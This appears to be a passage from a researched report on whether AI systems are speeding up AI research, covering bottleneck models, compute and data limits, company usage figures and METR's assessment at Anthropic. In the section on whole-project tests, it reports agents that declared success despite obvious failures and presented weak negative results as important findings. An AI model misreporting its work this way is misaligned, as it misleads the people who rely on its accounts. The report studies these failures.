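Secrecy has a similar drawback in the three-laboratory example. If one laboratory keeps learning from the others but stops sharing its own work, each of the other two gets only 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 improvements per round, and the whole field falls below the threshold. The secretive laboratory may move ahead of its rivals, but its own gains eventually fade too because it loses the feedback that was speeding everyone up.

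This changes once a laboratory's own number is above 1. Its improvements then multiply without outside help, so it can stop sharing and still accelerate. If the number for the field as a whole passes 1 while every laboratory's own number is still below 1, the first phase of an explosion will be distributed. A local takeoff becomes much more likely if only one laboratory passes 1 and its rivals can't copy its work quickly enough.

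## What could slow or stop the process?

The feedback loop depends on people, chips, data and electricity as well as software, and a shortage of any of them could slow it. Ideas also get harder to find, but the return to research already includes this effect.

### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 90 for writing code and 10 for deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days. It runs ten times faster, and better AI coding can't speed it up any further. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law:

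speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share.

| Share AI takes over | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a laboratory automates 99 percent of its research work instead of 90 percent, the maximum possible speedup rises tenfold, and automating the last one percent removes the limit. The laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and a very large one as it automates the last tasks.

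The tenfold figure can be too high for a team of specialists. If 90 people write code and 10 choose the experiments, instant coding helps only if the 90 can also choose experiments. The figure can also be too low, because a team with unlimited code might spend less time choosing and try more ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) therefore treats the strength of the bottlenecks as a third factor, alongside the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

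The share of tasks that only people can do can also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both reducing this share and making AI researchers cheaper to run. If each one percent improvement in technology reduces the share by half a percent, technology that is four times as good cuts it from 10 percent to 5 percent and raises Amdahl's limit from tenfold to twentyfold. If better technology only made AI cheaper to run, the limit would stay at tenfold.

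### Ideas within reach

AI may also be able to find only some of the available ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare it to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the high branches. Both work at METR. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is:

apples remaining = h × e^(−P−Q) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

Robots can reach a share h of the apples. P is people's effort multiplied by how quickly they find apples, and Q is the same for robots. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

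Suppose robots and people each pick apples from their own tree. The robots can reach only 40 percent of their apples, and each month they pick a fifth of the reachable apples that remain. The people can reach all of theirs and pick a twentieth of what remains each month. After four months the robots are ahead, with 76 percent of their apples left compared with 81 percent for the people. After two years the robots still have 60 percent left, while the people have 29 percent. Adding more robots would get them to 60 percent sooner, but they still couldn't reach the remaining apples.

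In one model of AI research, each new generation of AI produces a single jump in progress, whereas most models assume that better AI permanently raises the pace. The AI exhausts the ideas within its reach, and progress then depends on people again, who continue at the same percentage rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 AI agents could advance a well-optimised algorithm by about a week's worth of professional work, although elsewhere in the same piece they say about a month. Running the agent twice would not double the gain.

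One piece of evidence comes from a public competition to train a model as good as GPT-2 in the shortest time. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution was Muon, a new method for adjusting the network's weights. It cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions made with AI used standard programming techniques and cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent.

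*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems and human experts, classified 540 experiments proposed by 18 AI models. For models before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one experiment in 30 changed the structure of an existing component. This fits the apple-picking account of earlier models, but newer models may propose more ambitious experiments.

The model also allows for an explosion, because ideas from AI research make AI better at finding more ideas. Progress sustains itself if enough of the remaining ideas are only slightly too hard for each generation of AI to find. For that to happen, each doubling of METR's time horizon in one generation has to produce more than one doubling in the next. Progress slows down and stops if AI reaches a level of difficulty with few or no ideas to find. Cunningham and Shetty call this version of the model a proof of concept, and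 nobody knows how many ideas remain at each level of difficulty.

A breakthrough can open up new ideas but also lead researchers to exhaust them faster. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), this happened after each major advance from AlexNet to large language models. A field that concentrates on its most successful method may also neglect the ideas that the next breakthrough needs. Deep learning, for example, was a minority interest for decades. Automated researchers that learned from the same papers could make this neglect worse.

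### Computing power for experiments

Even an excellent automated researcher has to test its ideas, and the tests use chips. A million AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on fixed hardware if careful thought can replace many of the tests, but most of them would spend their time waiting for chips if every idea needs a large test.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, when a shortage of one limits the value of the other. In that case, an explosion on fixed hardware would require ideas to get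 easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and fitted two versions of their model.

| What research combines | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and computing power | 2.58 | Researchers can replace much of the computing power |
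| Researchers and experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Researchers can't replace experiments |

The results differ because the largest models grew quickly. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per researcher, as if they were substituting computing for researchers. But an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests they needed them.

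Neither estimate is reliable. The second, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a negative σ is impossible in the model. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so −0.10 is very weak evidence. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

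Tom Davidson responds to the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and fixed hardware. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is below 1 and measures how easily one can substitute for the other.

| σ | Maximum speed-up |
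|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed. By the same formula, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 would allow progress to speed up about 300 times. A small error in σ could therefore make a bottleneck look severe when it would hardly matter for years, or the reverse.

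Davidson thinks a sixfold limit is implausibly low for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Studies of other industries often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them more intelligent. Superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability.

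A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these get larger as the models do. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck but a weaker one against a mild bottleneck, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, who may have made up for the loss. Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so hardware would limit progress only in the later stages. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress will increase effective training compute at least a hundred-thousandfold within a year on fixed hardware.

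*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is more cautious. Ho and Whitfill estimate continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for OpenAI's spending on computing, 0.85 for its staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of language models. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, so total research input grows at about 1.15 a year. The return to research, r, is then 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96. If AI increases only the labour input, which has a third of the weight, the effective return drops to about 0.32. The same correction brings all their other estimates below 1. This correction depends on the assumption that each input's share of spending reflects its contribution to progress.

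Ho and Whitfill argue that better experiments would settle more than further statistical analysis. For example, an experiment could randomly assign computing budgets to researchers to measure how much their discoveries depend on computing power. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could afford to run these tests at the scale of the leading models.

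### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas show their value only in large training runs. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied where past gains in training efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small networks with and without individual improvements and compared how much computation they needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the ones they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far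 less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Transformers replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, and their advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, this change contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between network size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed 2.6. The combined factor is 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

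The measured rate of progress can therefore depend on the baseline. If developers train ever larger models of the same modern design, efficiency appears to improve by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a standard transformer.

Some gains in AI software depend on growing hardware and would stop if hardware were fixed. AI could still discover a successor to the transformer, and a company with enormous data centres could test it at their full scale. But estimates of r from years when hardware grew rapidly include the gains that depended on that growth. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate for a similar reason.

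The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues also covered only pretraining up to 2023, so they left out later progress from reinforcement learning.

### Data

Researchers usually count better training data as algorithmic progress, so Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, considers the term a misnomer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, claims that data accounts for a large part of this progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their designs are nearly the same. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much more closely aimed at the tasks its developers wanted the model to do. Companies now pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers.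 If progress depends on these experts, automating the search for better algorithms would leave much of the work at human speed.

Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this test with public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap, since the yearly rate they report for both together implies a factor of about 15, not the 44 obtained by multiplying the two.

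Their result supports Millidge, but small models probably gain more from careful filtering than large ones, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Most of the collections were also selected from the same web pages, and the gains from better filtering are limited.

AI might also speed up the work on data. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could try different selections of data, train a model on each and keep the best. In programming and mathematics, AI could also write practice problems and build training environments in which a computer checks the answers. Patel and Han did not test machine-written data, so their experiment doesn't show how far such data could replace human experts.

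Progress from such environments could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves rapidly on benchmarks for AI research and less at other valuable work. The feedback loop would then accelerate, but its effects outside the laboratory would be much smaller.

### Chips, power, money and politics

More hardware would relieve several of these bottlenecks, but the loops that improve it run more slowly because people have to manufacture and install each improvement. Even if AI designs a chip that is twice as fast and factories can make it immediately, a company that replaces a quarter of its chips each year would increase its total computing power by only 25 percent in the first year.

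Growth in computing may also slow before AI can do all of the research. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow almost 1,200-fold in five more years. A company that spends $1 billion on training today would need to spend about $116 billion, even if computing became ten times cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

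Politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met. But a developer banned from selling a model could still use it for research, so the ban would affect the acceleration only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Stopping training would interrupt the acceleration directly, for as long as the stop lasted.

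A pause at one company could also slow the others. In the earlier example of three laboratories that depend on one another's improvements, a pause at one would leave the other two below the threshold, just as secrecy would. But to stop the process, a pause would have to include any laboratory that could keep accelerating alone.

### Which brakes could prevent an explosion?

| Effect | Brakes |
|---|---|
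| Delay it | Shortages of chips, power or money; temporary pauses; slow automation of the last human tasks |
| Cap its speed | A fixed share of human tasks; experiments that thought can't replace; a minimum generation time |
| Prevent it | Combined feedback that stays below the threshold; a lack of new ideas within AI's reach; a lasting halt that includes every leading developer |

A cap on research speed can also end the acceleration. Suppose the tasks that still need people limit research to ten times its original pace, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. Once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, ideas are ten times harder to find, and the percentage growth rate has returned to its original level. A hundredfold gain could still transform AI, but continued acceleration would require the cap to rise.

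Software can probably improve a great deal before it reaches its limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a very rough estimate that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. The other limits would probably take effect long before this one.

Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviewed several of these bottlenecks in a note for METR. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

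## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It is harder to tell how much of the research AI systems do at Anthropic or its rival OpenAI, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public knowledge depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools, so they benefit commercially from impressive figures.

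### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

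Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had long put off such work, so the fixes, though useful, didn't bring its next model four years closer.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

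The gain depends on how much waste the original code contains, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. In the public contest to train a GPT-2-level model, where people had already removed most of the waste, AI's contributions saved far less.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models then rated the work. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work Claude leads rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction. It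 wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The index shows how much work people hand over, but it doesn't measure how much each task contributes to a better model, and a task that Claude leads may be routine.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

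By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents, which write and run code on their own, for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a chart in which this spending was roughly $150 early in July and then climbed steeply. He guesses that it rose because researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending is an input to research and doesn't show what OpenAI got in return.

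OpenAI reports that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The "intern" therefore meets OpenAI's definition largely because the definition allows for human direction.

### From more code to faster progress

Faster coding speeds up a research project only until the rest of the work limits its pace, as Amdahl's law implies. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing much more code, checking that code became a new bottleneck.

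The table shows how an eightfold gain in coding speed affects AI progress, assuming that coding used to take half of a project's time. It uses Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 for λ, which accounts for duplicated effort, and their estimate that half of AI progress comes from software.

| Activity | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 times |
| Completing a research project | 1.8 times |
| Progress in AI software | 1.4 times |
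| Overall AI progress | 1.2 times |

The real shares are unknown, and λ was meant for adding researchers, who may duplicate more work than existing researchers working faster. But even with better assumptions, an eightfold gain in code could easily produce a much smaller gain in progress.

One way to try to skip these steps is to ask staff how much more they get done. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had examined a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

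People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial tested tools that are now long out of date, and METR has struggled to repeat it. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that its newer experiment gave an unreliable signal. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure working time accurately when people ran several agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers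 up more than in 2025. Developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests this, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

### Can agents carry out a whole project?

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

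This is the most impressive of Anthropic's results, because the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents do research without a score to aim for. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before the findings were public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

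The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers.

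Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

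Older agents had failed in similar ways. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were building or evaluating their experiments. The agents drifted away from difficult plans, lost track of earlier work and declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth led to a paper that was accepted by a conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

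One explanation that reconciles these results is that agents do well when they can measure their success with a number, and badly when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. Much of AI research has such a measure, for example the time a training run takes. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work of this kind, and that new designs as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If that is right, agents with poor judgement could still speed up research a great deal.

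Anthropic has also tested judgement directly, using 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It asked various models what they would do next, and a separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher had taken 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in ten, a model with these success rates would beat them at about a quarter of all decisions, so it could be a valuable adviser but a poor replacement.

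### Have the trends bent?

If AI were making research much faster, measures of what AI models can do should rise more steeply. METR's time horizon has grown faster than before. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven in the earlier trend, while METR estimated in January 2026 that the doubling time was 89 days for the period since 2024.

The timing of recent AI progress doesn't fit well with the idea that AI systems' own research caused it. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year, when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code, and eightfold in the second. METR's newer estimate of one hour for Sonnet 3.7 makes the growth more even, at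 15-fold and then 12-fold, but still doesn't show an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People developed that method, so the acceleration doesn't show that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

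METR's measure reached its limit just as AI began to do more of the work in AI research. METR could only say that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was near the most its tasks could measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated about 40 hours from the model's results on other tests, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours.

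The Epoch Capabilities Index can still measure improvement in the best models. Its top score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, and the models released in 2026 have stayed close to that trend. Public evidence alone therefore does not show that AI has changed the pace of progress since reasoning models arrived.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The public index leaves out models that companies haven't released. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

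METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online reference entry *Epoch AI* explains that this version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

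The unreleased models affect this result. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend. With the unreleased models included, the estimate rose to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

The figure also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different choices, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A speed-up looks likely, but its size is very uncertain.

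METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that about 80 percent of it comes from the use of AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. That figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding in September, in its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the same report estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

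On the assumptions in the table above, a 1.8-fold rise in overall progress would require research projects to run about five times as fast. Anthropic's staff claimed even more in informal polls in October, when users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

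Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous work still plays a small part. So an agent can speed up a team whose members choose the questions and notice the dead ends, even if it fails to produce a publishable paper alone, as happened in tests by Kirgis and colleagues. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

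Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

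## Is the feedback strong enough today to sustain itself?

AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, but that doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. AI companies have also been hiring staff and buying chips, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. Two economic models from September and October 2026 use mostly public data to estimate the strength of the feedback. One estimates that the feedback today is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. The other covers the long run, and the feedback is strong enough in about half of its simulations.

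### What one more point of ability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues trace the effect of a better algorithm round the loop. It makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort leads to further improvements in algorithms. They use "intelligence explosion" only for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time, so they test for self-sustaining acceleration instead. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

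r × (research gain per point of ability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set r, the return to research, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have staff numbers and computing power for experiments. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72, models score about 6.5 points higher, which works out at 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal gain in compute. The condition then becomes

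1 × (research gain per point) × 6.5 > 1

so each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

No study has measured this gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate its average over a longer period. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

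Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles, which adds 4.5 points. At 9 percent per point, research effort rises by just under half, and with r at 1, efficiency eventually rises by the same proportion. That is less than the initial doubling, so each round adds less than the one before. All the rounds together turn one doubling into about 2.3 doublings, so feedback can contribute more than half of the total gain even when it is too weak to sustain itself.

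### Is 9 percent too high or too low?

That figure could easily be too high. Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. Labour is also only one input to research. If it has a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

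Spending offers another way to estimate the gain. Earlier research on the trade-off between training and running AI models implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same model. The effect on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which companies don't publish. If that share is a tenth, one more point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent.

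An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's informal polls of October 2026, staff reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier. A doubling meets the 15 percent threshold only if it comes from an advance of about five points or less. At twice the usual pace of roughly 15 points a year, Anthropic would advance five points in two months. The reported doubling took a few months, so even it probably falls short.

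The calculation leaves out a second loop, in which more efficient software lets the same chips do more AI research. METR tested how much additional AI labour achieves in the public contest to train a GPT-2-level model quickly. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests the second loop is weak for now, although the results for agents came from a single run.

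In a note for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft that they expect to revise. The paper doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which AI uses to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which it uses for other economically valuable work. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become extremely good at speeding up training code while improving slowly at running a hospital, perhaps because it lacked data on hospital work.

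They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to mathematics and much of programming, where computers can check the answers. It could become broad if, for example, a system built to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

The loop could also stall if AI can improve only some parts of training. Suppose two stages of training each use 50 units of computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress would speed up at first and then slow down until AI could improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Measurements taken during a growth spurt could show feedback above the threshold even though it was about to weaken.

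### Taking over tasks and doing them more cheaply

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects to models that treat many weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

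AI has to become cheaper to run and also learn to do more of the tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks people still do limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. But if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of the work. Chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers still run 1,000 after the AI learns to choose experiments as well as code them.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each part, which is the number of times that part doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, he counts doublings of the most research that could be done with unlimited AI labour, when only the human tasks limit it. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

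Efficiency: 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability: (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45 (before rounding the inputs)

The growth rates are continuous and yearly. Efficiency grows at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. METR's time horizon grows at 1.93, doubling every 131 days, and better software accounts for 0.46 of that growth. The 0.39 reflects how much the remaining human tasks hold back research.

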